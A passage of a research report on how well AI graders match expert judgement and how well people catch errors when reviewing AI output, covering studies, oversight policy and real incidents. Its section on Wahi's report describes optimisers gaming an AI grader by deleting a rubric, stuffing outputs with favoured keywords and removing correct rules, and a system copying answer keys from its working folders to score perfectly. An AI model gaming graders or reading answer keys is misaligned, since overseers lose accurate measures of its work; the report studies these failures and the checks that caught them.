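Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. At Cambridge, the weighted kappa between AI and human marks was close to what other research suggests for two human markers, but it was lower at the other two universities. Across all the essays, the AI and human marks fell in the same degree class about 44% of the time. Testing the system only at Cambridge would have led a university to greatly overestimate how well it would match human markers elsewhere.

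The three models agreed with one another much more than with the human markers. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and their marks hardly changed when they marked the same essays again. A university that checked one AI marker against another would therefore find reassuringly close agreement, but this would be weak evidence that either marker applied the university's own standards. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had almost no relation to the human marks.

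Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays on seven criteria. Times Higher Education reported the study under the headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up did give higher average marks than people, though one of those seven differences could have been due to chance. The averages depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.1 Instant's overall marks averaged 3.6 below the human ones when it received only an essay and the marking criteria, and 7.3 above when it marked the essays one after another in a single conversation.

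Both studies found that AI marks bunch in the middle, and this result seems more robust than the finding that AI marks generously. In the OpRaise study, the AI marks were 47% to 82% as spread out as the human marks, depending on the model and the university. The pattern was more extreme in the study by Kay and colleagues, where ChatGPT gave an average of about 66 to essays that people marked at 50 and about 67 to essays they marked at 80. Its marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Giving it examples of human marking, with or without feedback, helped only a little.

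A second human marker would also have given some essays marks closer to the middle. An essay that one person marks at 80 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so the next person will tend to give it less. Neither study shows how large this effect was, because Kay's essays each had a single marker and OpRaise used the final marks from ordinary examinations. But it can hardly explain why AI graders put only one mark between essays that people placed 30 marks apart. The AI marks were less bunched in the OpRaise study, perhaps because it used newer models and instructions tuned on human marks.

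For a university, bunched scores matter most for the strongest and weakest essays, where a few marks can decide a first-class result or a fail. A sales manager has the same problem if an AI grader gives nearly every reply a 7, because the average may look right while the worst replies go unnoticed.

### Which tasks suit an AI grader

These studies used different models, measures and kinds of expert, so comparing them cannot isolate what makes a task suitable for AI grading, but three differences stand out.

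AI graders did best when experts had already turned their judgement into specific questions. HealthBench's criteria are the clearest example, and in EuroExec the AI judge and individual experts also agreed slightly more on the checklist than on the general qualities. But a rubric alone is not enough. The essay markers had rubrics too, but a criterion such as "quality of argument" leaves most of the judging to the marker. It is also hard to predict which criteria an AI grader will handle well. Kay and colleagues expected ChatGPT to do better on content and citations than on the parts that asked students to reflect on their work, and found roughly the opposite. ChatGPT's marks for content were up to 16 points too high on average.

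Ranking AI systems is easier than judging single outputs. DeepSeek ranked six models in the same order as the experts after marking 413 answers from each. Errors on single answers largely cancel out over that many, but not when a student has one essay or a clinic has one e-mail to be graded. Grading is also easier when outputs differ widely in quality. TASTE's proposals all came from the same model, which may have left graders fewer obvious signs of quality, although the researchers in that study did see clear differences.

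The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. GPT-4.1 beat the office staff in RAND's essay test, but those staff had no advanced experience of marking. An AI described as "as good as a human grader" may have been compared with specialists or with whoever was available.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. Even within physics, a good result in one format was a poor predictor of results in the others.

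### When the experts disagree

If experts disagree, a company has to find out why before it can use their verdicts to check a grader. Baig's team recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons they disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements came from problems that more care or information could fix. In these cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, didn't know of earlier work, or found the text or the task unclear. Another 44% were differences of opinion about what an experiment was likely to show or how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

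Discussion didn't increase agreement among the researchers overall, though it can clear up misreadings. After discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 49% of the time, down from 53%. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%. Using only those judgements makes a test less noisy but removes the hard cases, so an AI grader that does well on it may still fail on an ordinary batch of work.

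More specific questions also reduce disagreement. Two experts graded a memo that one model wrote in answer to the grocery problem. One gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for general quality and the other gave it 1.8. They agreed more closely on the checklist of what the memo contained, crediting it with 2 and 1.5 of the 8 items.

Experts can compare systems reliably even when they disagree over single answers. The correlation between two EuroExec experts' quality scores was only 0.29, but about 100 problems would usually have been enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient experts also ranked the models in much the same order, though the harsh group could barely separate the top two. A company can therefore use a few experts who grade differently to choose between two versions of its system, as long as the same experts grade both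 versions and they grade enough replies.

Disagreement between a person and an AI grader can help identify individual outputs that need another look. In announcing the OpRaise report, the University of Cambridge (2026) suggested using AI as a "second pair of eyes" and sending an essay to another human marker when the two marks differ widely. Because AI marks bunch in the middle, this would flag mostly the best and worst essays. It would miss an essay that deserved a high mark but got a middling one from both.

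Some disagreements are about policy. One salesperson may accept a reply that postpones the question about patient data until the demonstration, while another insists on answering it in writing. Averaging their verdicts would give the grader a standard that neither holds. The sales director has to decide which rule applies and write it into the rubric. Until then, the company should report the grader's agreement on such replies separately from the rest.

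## Experiments on people who review AI output

Most of the professional judges in these comparisons had time to grade and didn't see the AI grader's verdict first. A salesperson who approves AI drafts between phone calls may miss errors that they would catch in a careful audit.

One experiment with doctors resembles the scheduling company's situation. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.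 This was a small simulation in which every physician worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from it whether patients would have received better replies from physicians working alone.

### What a good experiment measures

Counting the errors that reviewers catch isn't enough, because reviewers can also spoil good work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call it undercorrection when a reviewer accepts a wrong output and overcorrection when a reviewer rejects a right one. Suppose a share $e$ of drafts is bad, and the reviewer repairs a share $c$ of the bad drafts and spoils a share $w$ of the good ones. The share of bad replies after review is then

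$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

If 10% of drafts are bad and the reviewer repairs a third of them, review reduces the number of bad replies only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 3.7% of the good drafts. If only 1% of drafts are bad, the limit drops to about 0.3%. A reviewer whose habits never change can therefore go from helping to doing harm simply because the AI system has improved. (This treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are.)

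A good experiment also records how long the review takes. Clinicians in one simulation needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI-drafted clinical note, according to *For the record*, a review of research on such tools. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing a reply.

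Finally, the experiment should compare the reviewed output with what the person and the AI system each produce alone. These comparisons show whether the AI system helps the person and whether the person improves on the AI system.

### People with AI against each alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

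When people were better at the task than the AI system, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so they had to know when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

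Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, covers only generative AI, and uses almost entirely different studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

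AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check more. As they acknowledge, models from different families can make the same errors, so the agents' close agreement is only limited reassurance. But the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand, found the same pattern.

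In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had chosen questions on which the model was right 75% of the time.

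In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers and cited medical sources from an AI assistant called CORA, and could then change their own answers. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

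The table adds two older experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis, which used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for two different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Dermatology | 71% | about 88% | 83% |

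The 88% comes from the 192 dermatology questions that three physicians each assessed, while the other two figures in that row cover all 320. If CORA was about as accurate on the other 128, the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

The best evidence against this pattern comes from conversations with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 39% of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve.

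Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an earlier experiment, in which 1,621 people received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and could not ask the AI questions. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the recommendation did worse than people without it. Approving a finished e-mail is more like receiving a fixed recommendation than having a conversation.

Conversation doesn't always help, though. Recchia's participants could also question the model, and they still did worse than it did. They had started barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to check its answers against.

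### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

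Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. In Chanda's data, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%. Those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physicians had initially been right and CORA wrong.

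Training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3% for that group and 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The gap overstates automation bias, however, because the group given errors also lost three pieces of good advice. The trial had no group without AI to show how much of the gap came from that loss.

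Automation bias may be weaker when experts do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on suitable tasks. But the physicians in Biro's study were also doing a familiar job and still missed most of the faulty drafts.

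A reviewer also needs to know enough to recognise the error. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions to count. A new salesperson might similarly correct a mistyped price but approve a false statement about the law on patient data.

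In a second experiment by Recchia's team, participants checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Fluent text makes checking harder because a wrong answer can look as good as a correct one. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Citations were also strongly associated with the physicians' decisions in Chanda's experiment. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

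Omissions are a separate difficulty because nothing in a draft points to what is missing. A reviewer can look up a false citation, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Even so, Biro's physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) contrasts the physicians with AI graders of clinical notes, which had particular trouble with omissions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a salesperson may notice the missing answer about patient data when an AI grader doesn't.

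Errors are also much rarer in real use than in experiments. Researchers planted errors in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts and in half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer who approves dozens of good drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, so the experiments may overstate how alert reviewers are at work. They are even less informative about fatigue, because participants judged between 4 and 50 items, not a full day's worth.

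Review works well when reviewers know what the text should contain. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted the mention of it, and the least experienced physician left it in. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

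### Green's objection to rules that require oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an automated system. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, such as noticing a wrong recommendation and overruling it. He says the requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing it.

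Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

The consulting firm BCG blames poor design instead. It says companies give reviewers targets that reward speed, show them no evidence against the output and make it hard to get a rejection accepted. BCG expects reviewers to do better when they have time, relevant experience, written criteria and a simple way to report problems. The firm advises companies on adopting AI, and it bases its recommendations on its own experience rather than test results.

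Green and BCG both accept that having a reviewer does not prove that the review works. They disagree about whether an organisation may assume that a well-designed review will work. Biro's results favour Green, since the physicians had relevant experience and could edit every draft, although they may have lacked other things BCG recommends.

### Testing the designs

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. But the physicians in Chanda's study all answered first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

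Judging first takes little extra work when a salesperson is checking an AI grader, because the grader's verdict only has to be hidden until the salesperson has read the draft. It takes far more work when the AI system writes the reply, because the salesperson would have to write one too.

**Planted errors.** BCG suggests occasionally inserting a known error and telling reviewers when they miss it. This is a good way to measure how well people review. If 2% of drafts are bad, 200 drafts contain only about four errors, which is too few to judge a reviewer by. If the company plants 20 faulty replies and the reviewer catches 15, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A company that planted only mistyped prices would get a catch rate like the 82% in Beck's experiment, when the rate for errors of understanding might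 be closer to 31%.

It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Beck's team showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. Participants got no feedback on the first three, so the experiment doesn't test the alert that BCG proposes.

BCG also recommends comparing how often reviewers reject outputs with how often testing found errors. If testing found that 20% of outputs were wrong and reviewers reject 5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors. But equal rates are weak evidence that reviewers are rejecting the right outputs, because someone who rejected 20% of outputs at random would catch only about 20% of the errors.

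**Risk-weighted review.** A company can have people read every reply on a dangerous subject and only a sample of the rest. The sample matters because whatever selects the risky cases will miss some. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. The simulation assumed that people correct 80% of the real errors they are shown, far more than Biro's physicians did.

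Results from such a sample need weighting. Suppose salespeople read all 100 replies that mention patient data and 50 of the other 900, and find ten bad replies in the first group and two in the second. They read one in 18 replies in the second group, so each bad reply they found there counts as 18. The estimate for the whole batch is therefore 46 bad replies, rather than the 12 they found.

The amount of review needed also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that the second system better indicated when it was likely to be wrong.

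**Less work for reviewers.** Beck's participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value afterwards. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. If a company mainly wants to stop bad replies, it should therefore let reviewers reject a draft with one click and leave the rewriting for later. Paying for accuracy didn't help in this experiment, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%.

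The pathologists gave in to wrong suggestions about as often with time pressure as without it, but their errors were larger under pressure. None of these experiments tested a limit on how many drafts a person reviews in a day. A company can at least check that the workload is possible. A reviewer who spends 4.5 minutes on each draft can handle about 13 an hour, so a quota of 40 an hour would not leave enough time for that kind of editing.

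Records of edits can help show whether reviewers are keeping up. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-written notes unchanged, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. An unchanged note may have been good, but differences that large are a reason to check what each physician is approving.

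**Pointing to passages.** An AI system that shows reviewers where to look should help if this makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance in that situation but can increase it in others. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not weaken the influence of its biased answers. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who were wrong accepted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when a cited source seemed to support it and 34% when none did, but physicians also accepted wrong answers more often when a source seemed to support them.

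Evidence against an answer may be more useful. Recchia's team showed half the participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. This brought no significant improvement overall, but participants who saw both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, which are the cases that matter for a safeguard. The finding came from an exploratory analysis with a model that is now obsolete, so it needs repeating.

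Some newer ideas have no results yet. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes pointing lawyers to omissions and unsupported claims, the errors that are hardest to see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial of accuracy reminders and colour-coded confidence signals that was still recruiting participants in March 2026.

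### Evaluating the person and the AI together

If a salesperson reviews every draft an AI system writes, customers receive the joint work of both, and testing the AI system alone doesn't measure the quality of that work. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should make such teams a main object of evaluation. One of their reasons is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage developers to build systems that replace people. Tests of teams would reward systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty and help their users learn.

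As a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues propose using real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI system alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would measure code quality, time taken, how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions, and whether people could solve more problems unaided afterwards. For oversight work, Kulveit and colleagues would prioritise the share of errors detected and whether reviewers can stay attentive.

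People are slow and expensive to test, and they vary, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues address these problems with three levels of testing. Cheap tests of the AI system alone would screen every version, simulated users would help to compare designs, and real people would take part only when a system is close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias. Simulations are therefore a poor way to test how people review AI output, because such a test has to measure fatigue and bias, among other things.

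A team test may also favour removing the person. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when the AI system was the stronger partner, it did better alone on average than with a person. A company that finds the same result and looks only at accuracy will conclude that review wastes money. Kulveit and colleagues would also count other benefits, such as what people learn and how much control they keep. For the scheduling company, the seriousness of errors matters too. A salesperson who makes ten good e-mails slightly worse but stops one false promise about patient data may be worth keeping as a reviewer, even though the average score falls.

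The result also depends on the reviewer. Riedl and Weidmann separately estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and the correlation between the two was at most 0.64. The company's best salesperson may therefore not be its best reviewer, and the company would have to test several people on the same drafts to find out.

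## Failures in use and who answered for them

Researchers planted the errors in most of those experiments, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineering report from September, describes errors that nobody planted. For several months, Wahi ran AI systems that reviewed contracts, checked clauses against company policy or rated the quality of code, and used other language models as optimisers to improve them. An optimiser rewrote a system's instructions, the system worked through a set of test cases, and the new instructions stayed if the score didn't fall. On much of this work an AI grader decided which cases passed, so the optimiser was in effect learning to satisfy the grader.

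### How the scores went wrong

In an early prototype, the optimiser was working on a grader that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program entered a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the grader's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the program kept the version with no rubric.

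Graders also gave misleading results when their rubrics were intact. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, a fault that crashes programs under sustained load. An expert gave the same service 1. In a contract test, a system correctly reported an illegal three-year term, but the grader failed it for overlooking a stray semicolon.

Another grader, which marked written explanations, was more likely to pass those that contained certain key terms. The optimiser added a stock opening full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faults in the documents.

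Some systems could also open files, and they found the expected answers among earlier results in their working folders. One copied them and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases, compared with 32 when it had no access to files. Wahi noticed because the answer key for one case wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious breach, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach. Cheating may not explain the whole gap, since removing file access also made four cases time out in one of the tests.

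### Why optimisation magnifies a grader's errors

A wrong grade makes the score of a one-off evaluation slightly wrong, but in a loop like Wahi's it can change the instructions and so affect every later output. For example, a bug in a data import labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, and the grader marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job.

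The optimiser uses only the reported pass rate. The scheduling company's earlier grader passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If new instructions raise the share of good replies from 70% to 80%, the reported rate rises from 75.5% to 82%. But it also rises to 82% if the share of good replies stays at 70% and the bad ones become persuasive enough that the grader passes 52% of them. The optimiser scores both changes the same, and adding a phrase that makes the grader more likely to pass a reply is often easier than getting the law on patient data right.

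An old calibration sample wouldn't reveal the difference, because correcting the 82% with the old error rates gives 80% in both cases. Experts would have to label replies written under the new instructions.

Trying many versions inflates the score even if none of them exploits the grader. Suppose the optimiser writes 20 versions, each with a true score of 70%, and the company tests each on a different 100 replies. By luck alone, the best will typically score about 78%. Testing the winner again on new replies would expose this error, but it wouldn't catch replies that are bad but persuasive, because the grader would overrate those again.

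### Checks that an AI grader cannot overrule

Wahi kept the AI graders but made their decisions subject to fixed rules. In the redesigned system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes to the instructions and a third reviews the drafts, but none of them can put a change into effect. Before the review, a program checks that each draft adds at most one example, normally makes no more than two edits, doesn't tell the system to open files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. A draft that fails these checks is rejected even if the AI reviewer approves it.

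After each change, the system reruns the test cases, and the old instructions are restored if the pass rate falls. The systems run without access to stored answers. When there are enough cases, Wahi withholds some from the models that draft changes. Wahi also includes cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

These checks were triggered 13 times in about 50 rounds. In six of those cases, the AI reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples but the program allowed only one. The count also includes the missing rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

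Repeating the test cases is a weaker check than it looks, because an AI grader decides which cases pass in the free-form contract work. A change that is graded higher only because of its wording could raise the pass rate on the held-back cases too. Wahi lists three of the eleven kinds of failure as unsolved, including the grader's tendency to rank trivial faults above serious ones.

The report's numbers are also less reliable than its accounts of events, as Wahi largely admits. Every model came from one family, so the findings may not apply to others, and the reviewer may make the same errors as the model whose drafts it reviews. The pass rates come from single runs, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. In the largest set, the pass rate on 19 held-back cases rose by 10.5 points. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but it amounts to only two more cases passed.

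Engineers produced the reference ratings for 15 of the 54 software directories in the code test, and a model tuned to match them rated the other 39. This weakens one of the report's main recommendations, that a grader should write its reasons before its score. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric lowered the number of exact matches with the reference ratings from 25 to 23. Putting the reasons first then raised it to 28, a gain of three over the original rubric that could easily be chance.

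A single run is enough, though, to show that an optimiser can delete a correct rule because a grader marked the right answer wrong.

### Errors that reached a client, a customer and a court

The next three failures affected people outside the organisation. None involved an AI grader, but they show what checks each organisation had in place and who bore the consequences when those checks failed.

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In a letter to the finance department that September, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.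 The staff had training in using AI responsibly, and the firm wrote that they had reviewed the output and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified".

Deloitte (2025) gave a less flattering account in its apology to DEWR the next month, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The effective check came from an outsider, a welfare academic who had raised concerns about the errors, according to a journalist's enquiry included in correspondence from DEWR. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of a contract originally worth roughly A$440,000, and taxpayers paid the rest.

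**Air Canada.** *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that and the bereavement fare.

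Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't mention any review of the chatbot's answers before or after customers saw them. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" only after Moffatt sent it a screenshot, and Moffatt bore the cost for 15 months. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models specifically.

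**Sullivan & Cromwell.** In April 2026 this New York law firm filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that included citations invented by AI. The firm's letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), says that lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and that the training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The people who prepared the motion didn't follow the firm's AI policy. A separate review of citations then missed the AI's errors, along with others that seem to have been human mistakes.

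Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in an AI-generated motion from Sullivan & Cromwell. The motion contained around three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. In a letter, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner took responsibility, apologised to the court and the other firm, and promised a corrected motion the same day, but did not offer to pay the lawyers who had checked the original.

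Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in another case, a New York judge did order a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, and such sanctions can cost a client far more than the fine costs the lawyer.

### What single cases can show

These cases show that having a written policy, training or prestigious staff doesn't guarantee that review works. They don't show how often review fails, because nobody reports an invented citation that a reviewer deletes or that everyone misses. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, cites a database of similar legal incidents that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. More lawyers may be using AI, and more of their opponents may be looking for its errors, so this growth doesn't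 show that lawyers are checking less carefully.

The cases are also weak evidence that expert judgement was missing, because somebody could have caught many of the errors by checking whether an article exists, whether a judgment contains a quotation, or whether the chatbot's answer matches the airline's policy. A program can do some of these checks, and an AI system with access to the sources can do much of the rest. Sullivan & Cromwell's human reviewers missed both the AI's errors and those made by people.

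### Who should answer for a decision

One argument for human oversight is that somebody harmed by a decision can reasonably expect someone to explain it, put it right and pay for the damage. An AI grader can't pay a refund or answer to a judge, so a person or an organisation has to be answerable, however accurate the grader is.

A company can be accountable for a decision that no employee made by hand. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible without asking whether an employee had read the chatbot's answer. Suppose salespeople let through ten bad replies in every thousand and an AI grader lets through five. If the company has salespeople decide instead of the grader, five more customers in every thousand get a bad reply, and the company is accountable for the errors either way. Accountability still requires a person who has the authority to decide whether the company relies on the grader,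 knows its measured error rates, and can stop using it.

A person who has lost a job or a benefit may want reasons from someone who understands the case and can change the outcome. An organisation can't offer that if nobody there has looked at the case.

Green's objection about blame applies here, since a reviewer with no time to check the work mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it.

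A Delaware case comes close to testing this objection. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. The judge may have spared him because he took responsibility, or because he'd had little chance to check the brief. If it was the second reason, the penalties reflected how much control each lawyer had.

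The objection is strong against rules that require only a person's name or signature, but it is no reason to excuse the organisation. If a sales director sets a quota of 40 replies an hour and a salesperson misses a false promise about patient data, the director should answer for it, because the director decided how much checking was possible.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in regulated products. A system that drafts sales e-mails would probably not count as high-risk.

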